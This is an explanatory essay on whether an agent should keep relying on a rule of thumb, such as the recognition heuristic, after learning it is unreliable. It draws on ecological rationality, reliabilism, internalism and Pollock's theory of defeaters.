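# Whether AI agents should keep using a heuristic after learning it is unreliable

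## Rules of thumb, success rates and kinds of evidence against them

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a fast procedure that ignores some of the available information and does not guarantee a correct result. For example, a visitor looking for dinner in a strange town might consider only the 3 of 14 restaurants that serve sushi and choose among them by price, ignoring whatever the other 11 serve. *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, which gives a version of this example, defines a heuristic as a process that uses limited information on the assumption that the task suits it.

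People, animals and computer programs all rely on rules of thumb, often only because the rules have usually worked. An agent (anything that forms judgments and acts on them) may then get evidence that its rule fails in its current situation. Whether it should keep using the rule is partly a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and partly one for decision theory, the theory of choice under uncertainty. Psychology is also relevant because psychologists have measured how often particular rules succeed.

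Agents use heuristics because their time, memory and computing power are limited. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, fully checking the consistency of only 140 logically independent beliefs would involve about 1.4 × 10^42 cases and take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, or perhaps four by later estimates. In *Reasoning with heuristics*, the philosopher Brett Karlan (2021) argues that a reasoner with such limits cannot apply the ideal method perfectly. It must either apply that method badly or use a heuristic, and the heuristic often gets more answers right.

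In *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm make the stronger claim that a heuristic can be more accurate than a more elaborate method, apart from the effort it saves. Their example is the rule of dividing one's savings equally among all the funds on offer. A study they report compared this rule with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods learned from ten years of stock data and the equal split used none, yet it came first, second and fifth on three standard financial measures, and no method consistently earned better returns. Gigerenzer and Sturm note that an optimiser with error-free estimates would win, and that with 50 funds the best-known optimising method would overtake the equal split after about 500 years of data.

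### The recognition rule

One of the simplest heuristics concerns the question which of two cities is larger. If you have heard of one and not the other, pick the one you have heard of. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), named this the recognition heuristic and worked out its arithmetic. The rule applies only to pairs in which a person recognises exactly one city, so only those pairs count towards its success rate:

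success rate = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of such pairs the rule gets right and W is the number it gets wrong. The pairs come from a reference class, a fixed set of objects such as the hundred largest German cities, and the figure has no meaning without one. For University of Chicago students judging German cities, the figure was about 80%.

The rule works only when people have not heard of some of the options. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. Two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all of the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. The sample was too small to prove much, but when the BBC later asked radio listeners whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, 82% in London answered correctly, compared with 65% in New York. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) report this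 as an informal replication in *The recognition heuristic*.

People are more likely to recognise large cities because those cities are in the news more often. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles that mentioned German cities in twelve years of the *Chicago Tribune*. The number of articles correlated at .70 with a city's population and at .79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised its name. Recognition followed coverage more closely than it followed population. For example, Essen and Dortmund are big cities, but they had little coverage and low recognition rates.

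The link between recognising a city and its being large can break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveller guesses which of two cities is larger by picking the one she recognises. In her usual environment, where she learns names through ordinary news and talk, this rule is right in 80 of 100 pairs. Someone now hands her a list on which the names she knows come from disaster reports. Floods and industrial accidents make small places famous, and on this list the rule is right in 45 of 100 pairs. She would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right in about 50, or by picking the city she doesn't recognise, which would be right in 55.

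How much this costs her depends on how often she uses the rule. Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine a girl who recognises 50 of the 100 largest German cities and takes a test on all 4,950 possible pairs. She can use the rule on 2,500 of them. On 1,225 pairs she knows neither name and guesses, and on the remaining 1,225 she knows both and falls back on other knowledge, which is right 60% of the time. With the rule at 80% her score is

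(2,500 × 0.80 + 1,225 × 0.50 + 1,225 × 0.60) / 4,950 ≈ 0.68,

which beats the 60% of an older sister who recognises every city and so can never use the rule. Put the invented 45% in place of the 80% and leave everything else alone, and she falls to about 50%, level with a younger sister who has never heard of Germany. Nothing about the girl's memory or her way of reasoning has changed.

### Good or bad relative to an environment

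Ecological rationality is the view that a rule is good or bad only relative to an environment. An environment is the class of situations in which an agent uses the rule, and each environment has its own statistical regularities. On this view, nobody can judge the recognition rule without specifying the environment. Gigerenzer and Sturm hold that no strategy, including optimising methods, is superior in all environments.

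The success rate of the recognition rule varies with the objects being compared. Goldstein and Gigerenzer surveyed 20 residents of Berlin and found an average success rate of .95 for the ten largest Indian cities, .69 for the longest rivers and .64 for the largest seas. Changing the question can matter as much as changing the objects. Recognising the name of a Swiss city predicts a larger population with a success rate of .86, but it predicts the city's distance from the centre of Switzerland with a success rate of .51, which is about chance.

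Gigerenzer and Sturm count the recognition rule as ecologically rational wherever its success rate exceeds one half, while Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in their 2011 review, require a rate substantially above chance. Both standards compare the rule with guessing, which is too easy a test for an agent that has other information. A rule that succeeds 55 times in 100 meets the first standard but is still a poor choice for an agent that can consult an atlas. Karlan regards recognition as mainly a strategy for rational guessing. He argues that when better information is within reach, a reasonable person gets it and does not treat the guess as a settled belief.

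Environments also change, sometimes because other people profit from the rule. Goldstein and Gigerenzer point out that a firm can buy name recognition through advertising without improving its product. Shoppers who assume the familiar brand is better will then be mistaken. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which someone has engineered the information environment to make false reports seem credible. Heuristics that suited the old environment usually fail systematically in the new one. Machines designed to use heuristics depend on their environment in the same way. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) presents an artificial assistant, based on ecological rationality and simple heuristics, that both learns and revises its predictive models.

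People seem to check whether the rule suits the task. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe two steps. A person can use the rule only if she recognises one object and not the other, and she then evaluates whether she should use it. In the Swiss study, people's answers agreed with the rule on 89% of the population questions but only 54% of the distance questions. Across 43 experimental conditions, the rule's success rate correlated at .57 with the share of answers that agreed with it. The check is far from reliable, though. When an experimenter picked pairs of mountains so that recognition was nearly useless within the sample, people still followed it much of the time, apparently because nothing warned them that the sample was unusual. Recognition also comes to mind before other knowledge does, and people follow it more under time pressure. The philosopher John Pollock called fast built-in processes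 that assume a normal environment "quick and inflexible modules". Gigerenzer and Goldstein admit that how the evaluation works is not yet well understood.

### Three senses of "justified"

The traveller with the disaster list is using a rule that fails more often than it succeeds, and she may not know it. Whether she is justified in using it depends on which sense of "justified" is meant, and philosophers use at least three that matter here.

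Externalist justification depends on facts such as the rule's actual success rate, whether or not the agent knows them. The traveller has this justification in her usual environment, even if she has never wondered why the rule works. She loses it as soon as the disaster list replaces the old one, before she notices anything.

Internalist justification depends only on what is available to the agent, such as her evidence and her beliefs. While the list looks ordinary to her, her long record of success supports the rule as well as it did the day before, so she keeps her justification even though her answers are now worse than guesses. She risks losing it only when she hears news about the list. Conversely, if a friend falsely told her that an ordinary list was full of disaster towns, the rule would be as reliable as ever, but her evidence would count against it.

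Reflective justification also requires the agent to have, and be able to use, a reason to think that the rule suits the situation. A tally of past successes is not enough by itself, because it does not show whether the present list resembles the earlier ones. Goldstein and Gigerenzer similarly note that their formula gives the expected accuracy of the recognition rule but does not explain why recognition is informative. Someone who knows about the newspapers has that explanation and can predict that the rule will do badly on a list of disaster towns, whereas someone who knows only the success rate of 80 in 100 would have to learn this by using the rule and getting answers wrong.

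It is debatable whether ordinary users of a rule need anything so demanding. Karlan mentions, but does not adopt, a strongly intellectualist view on which a step from premises to a conclusion counts as reasoning only if the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, perhaps consciously. Many uses of heuristics would then not count as reasoning. Karlan replies that such steps are worth evaluating whatever we call them.

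### What the bad news is about

Evidence against a rule of thumb can apply to a single case, to one environment, or to every use of the rule. Each kind calls for a different response, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

The traveller is comparing Chernobyl with a city she has never heard of, and she remembers that she knows Chernobyl's name only because of the nuclear accident. That gives her a reason to distrust the rule's answer for this pair. It gives her little reason to doubt the success rate of 80 in 100, which already allows for 20 failures, and this may be one of them. If she knows the population of both places, she does not need the rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein insist on this point against critics who took such cases as counterexamples. They argue that the recognition rule is for inferring what one does not know, so it does not apply when a person can look up or deduce the answer.

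News about an environment affects every pair on the list at once. When the traveller learns where the names came from, she learns that the rule now succeeds 45 times in 100, even if no particular city looks suspicious to her. Epistemologists call this an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that recognition gave her answers without showing that any given answer is false. With an ordinary list back at home, she can still expect the rule to succeed 80 times in 100.

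The most sweeping evidence against a rule of thumb shows that it works nowhere and that its record came from luck or counting errors. For example, picking the city whose name comes first in the alphabet might succeed on one short list but do no better than chance over many lists. Using recognition to choose stocks may be a real example, at least within investing. An early study found that portfolios of recognised companies did as well as or better than professional funds. Karlan notes that two later attempts to replicate this result failed, though defenders objected that the first had sampled only college students. If the failed replications are sound, the original result gave investors little reason to rely on recognition in any market.

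The difference between a bad case and a bad environment can depend on how widely one draws the class. Chernobyl is unusual among European cities but typical of places famous for disasters. Gigerenzer and Goldstein discuss an experiment in which Stanford students compared invented cities, such as "Heingjing", with real places that the experimenter had picked for special reasons, including Chernobyl. The students chose the place they recognised less than half the time, which the experimenter took as evidence against the recognition heuristic. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reply that the pairs belonged to no real reference class, so neither the experimenter nor the students could estimate any success rate. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not solve the students' practical problem. Agents often have to decide whether a few strange items are exceptions in a familiar class or the first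 sign of an unfamiliar one.

The decision is hard mainly when an agent learns that a rule is unreliable in its current environment. A single bad case justifies at most an exception, and a rule that fails everywhere no longer has the good track record that justified using it. A rule that fails here but works elsewhere still has a good track record, which was the agent's only reason for using it. The agent must then decide how much weight to give that record in an environment where it may no longer apply.

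An agent may use a heuristic because it has usually worked, then get evidence that its success rate in the agent's current environment is too low to rely on. Should the agent keep using the heuristic there, and does the answer change if the agent can reflect on why its actions are justified?

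## Justification by success alone

On the simplest answer, only results matter. The traveller should use the recognition rule wherever it works and drop it wherever it fails, whatever she believes about it. The argument for this answer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A limited agent should use whichever of its available methods serves its goals best in its current environment.
2. Which method does so is a fact about the methods and the environment.
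3. So a method's success rate in that environment is enough to make using it rational.

Theories of bounded rationality, which concern how agents with limited time, memory and information should think, support the first premise. David Thorstad (2024), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, gives three reasons why heuristics are often rational for such agents. First, greater accuracy takes more effort, and a heuristic often strikes the best balance between the two. Second, agents aren't required to carry out calculations they can't do. Third, simple rules sometimes predict better than elaborate ones, which can fit random variation in a small sample.

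The conclusion does not follow from the first premise, because the best available method may still be a bad one. Psychologists usually call a method ecologically rational in an environment if it outperforms some rival there on a criterion such as accuracy or speed. Dusi (2024), in *Reliabilist epistemology meets bounded rationality*, imagines two methods that are right 30% and 20% of the time. The first would be rational under this definition, which Dusi thinks nobody would accept. He proposes that a method must also exceed a minimum success rate, plausibly well above 50%.

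Requiring a minimum success rate seems right for beliefs but doubtful for actions. Suppose someone must bet on a ten-horse race, and her best method names the winner 30 times in 100. It makes sense for her to bet by it, but not to believe each time that her horse will win. Likewise, the traveller can use a rule to fill in an answer without believing that answer. The argument holds either way, because whether a method meets a minimum success rate depends on the method and its environment, just as a comparison with other methods does.

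Applied to beliefs, this conclusion is called process reliabilism. Alvin Goldman, who introduced the theory in the late 1970s, held that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, F. P. Ramsey gave an earlier version, published posthumously in 1931, which described knowledge as true belief that is certain and comes from a reliable process. Goldman's examples of reliable processes include perception, memory and good reasoning. His examples of unreliable ones include wishful thinking, guesswork and failing to take account of all one's relevant evidence. Every heuristic ignores some evidence, so Goldman's list counts against all heuristics, even those that meet his criterion because they usually produce true beliefs.

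### One rule in two environments

Dusi uses a rule called take-the-best to show that this conflict is real. An agent has to judge which of two companies is more creditworthy, using cues that each company either has or lacks, such as financial flexibility and qualified staff. A cue's validity is its success rate in cases where only one company has it, calculated as for the recognition rule. With take-the-best, the agent checks the cues from most to least valid until it finds one that only one company has, and picks that company. If there is no such cue, it guesses. A more thorough method, weighted adding, gives every cue a weight, adds up the weights for each company and picks the one with the larger total.

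Which method does better depends on how the weights fall. An environment is non-compensatory if each cue outweighs all the less valid cues put together:

W_j > W_(j+1) + W_(j+2) + …

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 meet this condition. If company A has only the top cue and company B has the other three, A's total is 1 and B's is 7/8, so both methods pick A. If the weights are instead 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, B's total rises to 2.4 and weighted adding switches to B, while take-the-best still picks A because it stops at the first cue.

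In non-compensatory environments, no method that adds up weighted cues can beat take-the-best, and take-the-best sometimes wins because it is less affected by chance patterns in the sample it learned from. In compensatory environments, weighted adding usually wins. The second premise is well supported, because an agent that knows none of this can follow the same steps in both environments and do well in only one.

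Dusi calls take-the-best unreliable in compensatory environments, meaning that it tends to produce false beliefs there. This doesn't follow from its being less accurate than weighted adding. A rule that is right 65 times in 100 is still reliable by his definition, even if weighted adding is right 72 times. The recognition rule is a clearer example of unreliability, since it works for judging the populations of Swiss cities but is no better than guessing for their distances from the centre.

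### Four cases

The argument covers the rule and the environment but not the agent's evidence. To see whether that matters, suppose the traveller's list is either ordinary, in which case her rule succeeds 80 times in 100, or full of disaster towns, in which case it succeeds 45 times in 100. In either case, a trusted friend may or may not have told her that the names come from disaster reports. If he said this about an ordinary list, he was sincere but had confused it with another.

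The traveller knows whether her friend has warned her, but she notices nothing in the names that would show which kind of list she has, so these four cases look like two to her. If he has warned her, she has the same memories of past success and the same report from him whether the rule is failing and the warning is true or the rule works and the warning is misleading. She could therefore adopt a policy of heeding such warnings or of ignoring them, but not one of heeding only the true ones.

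Philosophers call agents who are alike in this way internal duplicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists hold that the same beliefs are justified for any two internal duplicates. Some internalists count a thinker's whole mental life as internal, while others count only what she can access by reflection. Externalists deny that duplicates must be equally justified, so they can approve of the traveller in one case and fault her in another, even if she can't tell the two cases apart.

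According to the simplest form of process reliabilism, whether using a heuristic is justified depends on how often it succeeds in the agent's actual environment. On this view, regardless of the warning, the traveller is rational to use the rule on an ordinary list and irrational to use it on a disaster list.

A second version counts successes in normal conditions. Dusi adapts it from Beddor and Pavese, who take normal conditions to be those we would consider fair for performing and assessing the task. In their example, a man called Temp reads the temperature of a room off a broken thermometer. Unknown to him, a guardian angel keeps adjusting the thermostat so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, yet he doesn't seem rational. In normal conditions no angel helps and a broken thermometer misleads people, so this version counts Temp as irrational. Oddly, if ordinary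 lists are the normal ones, it also counts the traveller as rational to use the rule in all four cases, even when she correctly believes that she has a list of disaster towns.

Dusi's view combines the two ideas. A process is rational in a given type of environment if and only if it usually produces true beliefs there under normal conditions. If "lists of disaster towns" is the relevant type, his verdicts on the four cases match the plainest version's. The verdicts would differ if an angel secretly corrected the traveller's answers. Her rule would then succeed on the disaster list, but Dusi would still call it irrational there because it fails without the angel's help.

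In *Ecological rationality without externalism*, Thorstad (2026) tries to keep rationality relative to the environment without tying it to facts outside the agent's view. He claims that his account keeps many advantages of externalist accounts while avoiding key challenges, and he applies it to people caught in poverty traps. His 2024 book *Inquiry under Bounds* suggests how such an account could treat the traveller. According to Z Quanbeck's summary in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the book holds that an action is right when the agent possesses sufficient reason for it, and that which reasons she possesses depends on her evidence. To act rationally, she must also respond correctly to those reasons. A traveller who heard the warning but dropped the rule out of boredom would do the right thing without acting rationally.

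The last column of the table shows what that idea implies in the four cases, assuming the friend's warning is strong enough to outweigh the rule's good record.

| Case | Actual environment | Normal environments | Stated type of environment (Dusi) | Agent's evidence (after Thorstad's book) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule works, no warning | Rational | Rational | Rational | Rational |
| Rule works, misleading warning | Rational | Rational | Rational | Not rational |
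| Rule fails, no warning | Not rational | Rational | Not rational | Rational |
| Rule fails, true warning | Not rational | Rational | Not rational | Not rational |

If success alone justifies using a heuristic, a warning never changes the verdict, as in the first three columns. This is hard to accept when the warning is strong. A traveller who ignores her friend's warning and happens to have an ordinary list gets good answers, but she would have ignored him even if he had been right. Reliabilists often add a separate condition about this kind of evidence, which means giving up the claim that success is enough.

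The evidence-based view also has difficulties, because it must explain what it is to have evidence. If the friend put his warning in a letter that the traveller has in her bag but hasn't opened, it isn't obvious whether she has evidence against the rule or only the means of getting some. The same question arises if she remembers a flood or an explosion for each name on the list but hasn't noticed the pattern.

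### Choosing the environment

The first three columns also depend on how broadly we define the environment. Suppose that over a year the traveller judges 950 pairs from ordinary lists and 50 from disaster lists. Her rule gets 760 of the first group right and, on average, 22.5 of the second, a success rate of about 78%. If the environment is the whole year, the rule counts as reliable for every pair she judges, including those on the disaster lists. It is unreliable if the environment is the disaster lists alone. If the environment is a single pair, the success rate is either 0 or 100%, and calling the rule reliable would just mean that it gave the right answer.

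Thorstad argues in his 2024 paper that we can't judge a method by its result on a single problem, because one result is largely a matter of luck. We have to look at how the method performs across an environment of similar problems. That leaves open how similar the problems must be. The same difficulty arises with time. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to decide whether to judge a forecast by the present success rate, the rate over the whole past or the rate over some period around the present. Dusi reports that Frise considers this problem fatal to reliabilism, while Tolly thinks there are reasonable periods to choose. Dusi concludes that reliability should be relative to places as well as times.

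He describes an environment as combining features of the task, such as available information and time pressure, with features of the reasoner, such as memory and computing ability. He lists three features, taken from Gigerenzer and Sturm, that affect how well a method does: how uncertain the prediction is, how many alternatives there are, and how large a sample the method learned from. He says the list is incomplete.

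It would also help to require that we can describe the type of environment without mentioning how often the rule succeeds in it. "Non-compensatory" qualifies because it describes only the weights of the cues. "Lists compiled from disaster reports" also qualifies, and it explains why recognition fails there. "Pairs in which the more famous city is the larger one" does not qualify, because it guarantees that the recognition rule succeeds. This requirement excludes environments defined to make a rule succeed, but it still permits both the year of lists and the disaster list.

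Dusi's division between environments and normal conditions raises another problem. In judging whether it is rational to use a rule, he counts features of the environment, such as non-compensatory weights, but disregards abnormal conditions, such as the angel's help. If the traveller's disaster list is just another kind of list, using the recognition rule on it is irrational. But if a trickster compiled it to fool people who use that rule, it looks more like an abnormal condition. Dusi would then disregard the trick and call her rational, though she gives the same wrong answers for the same reason. Many real cases fall in between. A firm that buys fame for a poor product is manipulating its customers, but advertising is also a permanent part of the environment in which people shop.

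The available information is part of an environment on Dusi's definition, so the warning itself might be part of one. Suppose that nine in ten warnings like the friend's are true. Among the lists that come with such a warning, the recognition rule then succeeds

0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 80 = 48.5

times in 100. The rule is unreliable in that environment, and so the traveller is irrational to use it even if this particular warning is misleading. Dusi doesn't draw this conclusion, but his definition permits it. It brings his view much closer to the evidence-based one on the two cases with warnings. What still separates them is that the figure of nine in ten is a fact about warnings, which the traveller may not know.

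### The deceived thinker and the clairvoyant

Two thought experiments test whether success is necessary for justification and whether it is sufficient.

The first is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen published in 1984. A demon gives its victim, whom Dusi calls Danny, perceptions just like ours, except that in his world they are all false. His senses are completely unreliable, so the simplest version of reliabilism counts his beliefs as unjustified. Yet he has the same experiences as we do and draws the same conclusions from them, and it is hard to say what he should believe instead. Most people who therefore think his beliefs are justified will conclude that justification doesn't require a reliable process, at least not one that is reliable in the thinker's own world.

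Danny is like the traveller who has a disaster list and no warning. Each uses a method with an apparently excellent record, and neither has any hint that it now fails. Both are rational on the evidence-based view and on the view that considers only normal conditions. Dusi distinguishes them because he counts demons as abnormal but disaster lists as a type of environment. He argues that the demon interferes with a process that would otherwise work, whereas the list doesn't suit the rule. Their worlds do differ in this way, but it is hard to see why that should make one person less rational than the other.

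Laurence BonJour described the opposite problem in 1980. His character Norman has a power of clairvoyance that is completely reliable under conditions that usually hold, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day his power leads him to the true belief that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in believing this, and he uses the case against externalist theories of knowledge. He argues that under those theories Norman's reliability gives him knowledge, and that whatever is enough for knowledge should be enough for justification, so the theories must be wrong if Norman's belief isn't justified.

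Norman's case separates success from a record of success, which the four cases leave mixed together. When the traveller has an ordinary list and no warning, her rule works and she has a long record of its working. She is justified on all the views, so her case can't show whether the success or the record justifies her. Norman has a better success rate but no record. If he isn't justified, success alone is not enough, and the traveller needs her record too.

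The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several externalist replies. One is to insist that Norman is justified and offer a case where the same verdict seems more natural. Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent who goes to dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is polite and generous, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist. She is right, and has unconsciously picked up subtle signs of it. She can't name anything he did, yet Srinivasan holds that she knows he is racist and is justified in believing it. Many people find this more convincing than Norman's case, perhaps partly because we already know that people can read faces and tones of voice without being able to say how, while we have no such knowledge about clairvoyance. If so, our evidence about the method is influencing our verdict, even though Nour's success was supposed to be enough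 to justify her belief.

Another reply is that Norman has knowledge without justification. Some philosophers say this about chicken-sexers, who reliably sort male chicks from female ones without knowing how. A third group of externalists requires reliability plus some condition on the thinker's own perspective, such as intellectual virtue, and so can agree with BonJour about Norman. This position is defensible, but it abandons justification by success alone. Dusi concedes in a footnote that his view must count Norman as rational, because nothing about Norman's circumstances seems abnormal, and leaves the problem for later work.

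### Pollock's objection

In *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, John Pollock objects to reliabilism by asking what a rule for forming beliefs must be like to direct anyone's thinking, rather than by appealing to reactions to strange cases. Under a reliabilist rule, an agent should use processes that are in fact reliable, whether or not it believes they are. But an agent can't respond to a process's actual reliability. At most it can respond to its own beliefs about reliability, and a rule based on those would be internalist. Pollock concludes that reliabilism can't be a theory of how to think, and suggests that it is about something else, presumably the analysis of knowledge. He extends the point to all cognitive agents, including artificial ones.

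The objection needs a qualification, because agents can respond to actual success over time. People tend to abandon rules that keep giving them wrong answers. But they respond to the results they have seen, which may come from other cases. The traveller's confidence reflects how well her rule did on ordinary lists. If nobody tells her the right answers for the new list, the rule's success rate of 45 in 100 on that list can't affect what she does.

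The standard reply is that a theory can tell us how to evaluate conduct without providing a procedure for guiding it. "Buy the share that will rise most" correctly describes the best purchase but is useless as advice. Similarly, the actual success rate may determine whether using a rule was a good idea, even if nobody could have known the rate at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Alston argued for understanding justification in such evaluative terms because we lack the control over our beliefs that duties would require. Other externalists keep the language of duty but distinguish a justification from an excuse. Someone who fights off an apparent attacker who turns out to be harmless may have an excuse but not a justification. The traveller who gets no warning about the disaster list would similarly violate the standard but be blameless.

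This works fairly well for the unwarned traveller, but the misleading warning is a harder case. If she ignores her friend's warning and her list is in fact ordinary, she meets the standard and needs no excuse, yet she has been reckless. The externalist must add that an agent can be open to criticism even when her action is justified, and that this criticism depends on her evidence.

Thorstad accepts that a correct standard may be hard to follow. Replying to Quanbeck in Syndicate, he says that agents often struggle to identify the best of many options, and that this is a problem for every theory that requires the best option, including his own. He adds that good options are often easier to find than the best one. Pollock's complaint is stronger, because the unwarned traveller can't find out that her list is abnormal by trying harder with the information she has.

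Her case also gives a reason to doubt the first premise. One of Thorstad's reasons for letting limited agents use heuristics is that ought implies can, so nobody is required to do what she cannot do. If that excuses her from a calculation beyond her abilities, it should arguably also excuse her from detecting a failure that her evidence doesn't reveal. A defender of success alone can answer that she is able to drop the rule, since she could toss a coin instead. She could, but she would have no reason to treat this list differently from the ordinary lists on which dropping the rule would be a mistake.

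## Evidence of unreliability as a reason to withdraw trust

A warning gives the traveller a reason to treat her new list differently from ordinary ones. Epistemologists call such evidence a defeater because it defeats support that a belief would otherwise have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which support a conclusion unless something defeats them. A heuristic doesn't guarantee a correct result, so it gives prima facie reasons at most. *Heuristics, justification, and defeasible reasoning* (1995) accordingly likens qualitative heuristics to defeasible rules, whose conclusions later evidence can overturn.

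### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock, in *OSCAR*, explains two kinds of defeater using an object that looks red. Suppose you conclude that the object is red, but your colleague Claudio, whom you regard as highly reliable, tells you that it isn't. His testimony is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite of your conclusion. Suppose instead you learn that red lights are shining on the object, which can make things look red when they aren't. This is an undercutting defeater, like the news about the disaster list. It undermines only the inference from how the object looks to what colour it is.

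Both rebutting and undercutting evidence can affect the recognition rule, which leads the traveller to judge that a city she recognises is larger than one she has never heard of. If a geographer tells her that the unfamiliar city is larger, that rebuts her answer for this pair but doesn't affect her other answers. She then has to weigh two conflicting arguments, and the geographer's is probably better. Her friend's warning undercuts all her answers on the list, so she has to ask how much support her own argument still gives them.

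Probabilities make the difference more exact. Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, discuss a version from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, in which an undercutting defeater d cancels the support that evidence q gave to a proposition p:

Pr(p | q and d) ≈ Pr(p)

Here Pr(p) is the probability of p before the agent has either piece of evidence, and the left side is its probability given both. Let p be "the first city is larger", q be "the traveller recognises only the first city" and d be the friend's warning. Without any information, p has a probability of 0.5, and recognition raises it to 0.8. If nine in ten such warnings are true, the warning lowers it to 0.485, close to the original 0.5.

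If the traveller were certain that the warning was true, the probability that her answer was correct would be 0.45. The unfamiliar city would then be slightly more likely to be the larger one, so the warning would also slightly rebut her answer. It would be a pure undercutting defeater only if the success rate were exactly one half.

### Pollock's instruction for artificial agents

Pollock designed OSCAR, a computer program, as the basis for artificial agents that must act while knowing very little about the world. Such agents need inference schemes, or patterns of reasoning, that are reliable where the agents normally operate. An agent may discover that a scheme is unreliable in particular circumstances. Pollock holds that when the agent learns it is in those circumstances, it should not draw the inference, and should withdraw it if it already has.

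To follow this instruction, an agent needs to know that the scheme fails in a certain kind of situation and that it is now in one. The traveller might believe her friend's report about the list but carry on because she doesn't realize that disasters make small places famous. Or she might understand this but not know where the names came from. Pollock points out that evolution or a designer can supply the general knowledge in advance, by building undercutting defeaters into the agent along with its inference schemes. He says getting these defeaters right is often the hardest part of describing a scheme.

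Unlike a reliabilist rule, the instruction requires nothing of the traveller who gets no warning. Withdrawal is also provisional. OSCAR keeps track of its arguments and considers them all when working out which conclusions to accept. If the traveller learns that her friend had confused her list with another, his warning no longer counts against recognition, which supports her answers again.

Pollock adds that an agent may have to change its mind without receiving new information, because it constructs a new argument from what it already has. On his account, the traveller who remembers a flood or an explosion for each name but hasn't noticed the pattern can provisionally accept her answers, based on the arguments she has constructed so far, but should withdraw them once she notices the pattern.

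Pollock's instruction is less clear about small losses of reliability. Suppose the recognition rule succeeds 70 times in 100 on some list instead of the usual 80. The traveller has learned that her rule is less reliable than she assumed, but it is still informative. She would waste that information if she ignored recognition completely instead of just being less confident. The instruction is better suited to rules that have become nearly useless than to rules that have become somewhat worse.

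### Goldman's condition

Process reliabilists have more trouble with defeat, because a belief can come from a reliable process even when the believer has good reason to think it doesn't. Goldman raised this problem himself in 1979. He imagined that Jones's parents tell him he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that period. They made the story up, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He keeps believing his memories, which are genuine. His beliefs come from a reliable process, yet they don't seem justified.

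Goldman wanted to explain justification without using terms like "justified", so he couldn't require Jones to be justified in thinking his memory reliable. Requiring only that Jones think it reliable wouldn't help, since he might think so out of stubbornness. If that belief also had to come from a reliable process, animals and young children would have no justified beliefs, because they have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from.

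He tentatively proposed that a belief is justified if it meets two conditions:

1. It results from a reliable process.
2. The believer has no other reliable process available that, if she had used it as well, would have led her not to hold the belief.

The second condition also covers processes that are only conditionally reliable, such as reasoning, which usually gives true conclusions when it starts from true premises. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought properly about what his parents said. Goldman admits that Jones would then have given up true beliefs and gained nothing, but Jones couldn't have known that. By the same reasoning, a reliabilist who accepts Goldman's condition can fault the traveller who ignores a misleading warning about an ordinary list.

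Goldman's condition depends on which processes count as available. He includes recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, but excludes gathering new evidence, because a belief can be justified even if further research would have changed it. On this reading, the traveller's memories of floods and explosions would count against her if thinking about them would have changed her mind, but an unopened letter containing the warning wouldn't. Goldman accepts that the condition is vague and argues that our ordinary idea of justification is vague too. He also notes the technical problem that one can't use a second process in addition to the first if the two lead to different attitudes to the same question.

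### Beddor's counterexamples

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, argues that Goldman's condition finds defeat where there is none and misses it where it exists.

His first case is about Harry, who sees a tree and believes that it is there. Harry is also good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger would have advised anyone to believe in 1975, when Unger was a sceptic, and he suspends judgement whenever it occurs to him that Unger would advise it. If Harry had used this ability, he would have stopped believing the tree was there. The ability is reliable and available to him, so his belief is unjustified by Goldman's condition. Yet Harry isn't thinking about Unger and has no reason to doubt what he sees.

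Beddor invents Shmunger to answer the objection that a process which always leads to suspended judgement isn't a reliable way of forming beliefs. Shmunger is right about mathematics, physics and history, and is a sceptic only about trees. Someone who could predict and adopt all of Shmunger's opinions would have a very reliable process, but having it would give them no reason to doubt that a tree in plain view is there.

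In the second case, Masha tells Clarence that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, later tells him that budget constraints have ended the search. Clarence hates Victor so much that no amount of reflection could make him believe anything Victor says. No process available to Clarence would therefore have led him to give up his belief in the opening, so his belief satisfies Goldman's condition. But Victor's report is as good a reason for Clarence to change his mind as it would be for anyone else. Under the same condition, a traveller could ignore her friend's warnings if she were incapable of believing him.

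Baker-Hytch and Benton add a case in which the source of the contrary evidence is unreliable. Jane believes the bank is open on Saturday, and then Tom confidently tells her it isn't. Tom is a habitual liar, but Jane has no way of suspecting this. Because trusting Tom's word is not a reliable process, Goldman's condition doesn't require her to take account of what he said. It still seems that she should. A false warning from a habitual liar can therefore defeat a belief, provided that the listener has good reason to trust him.

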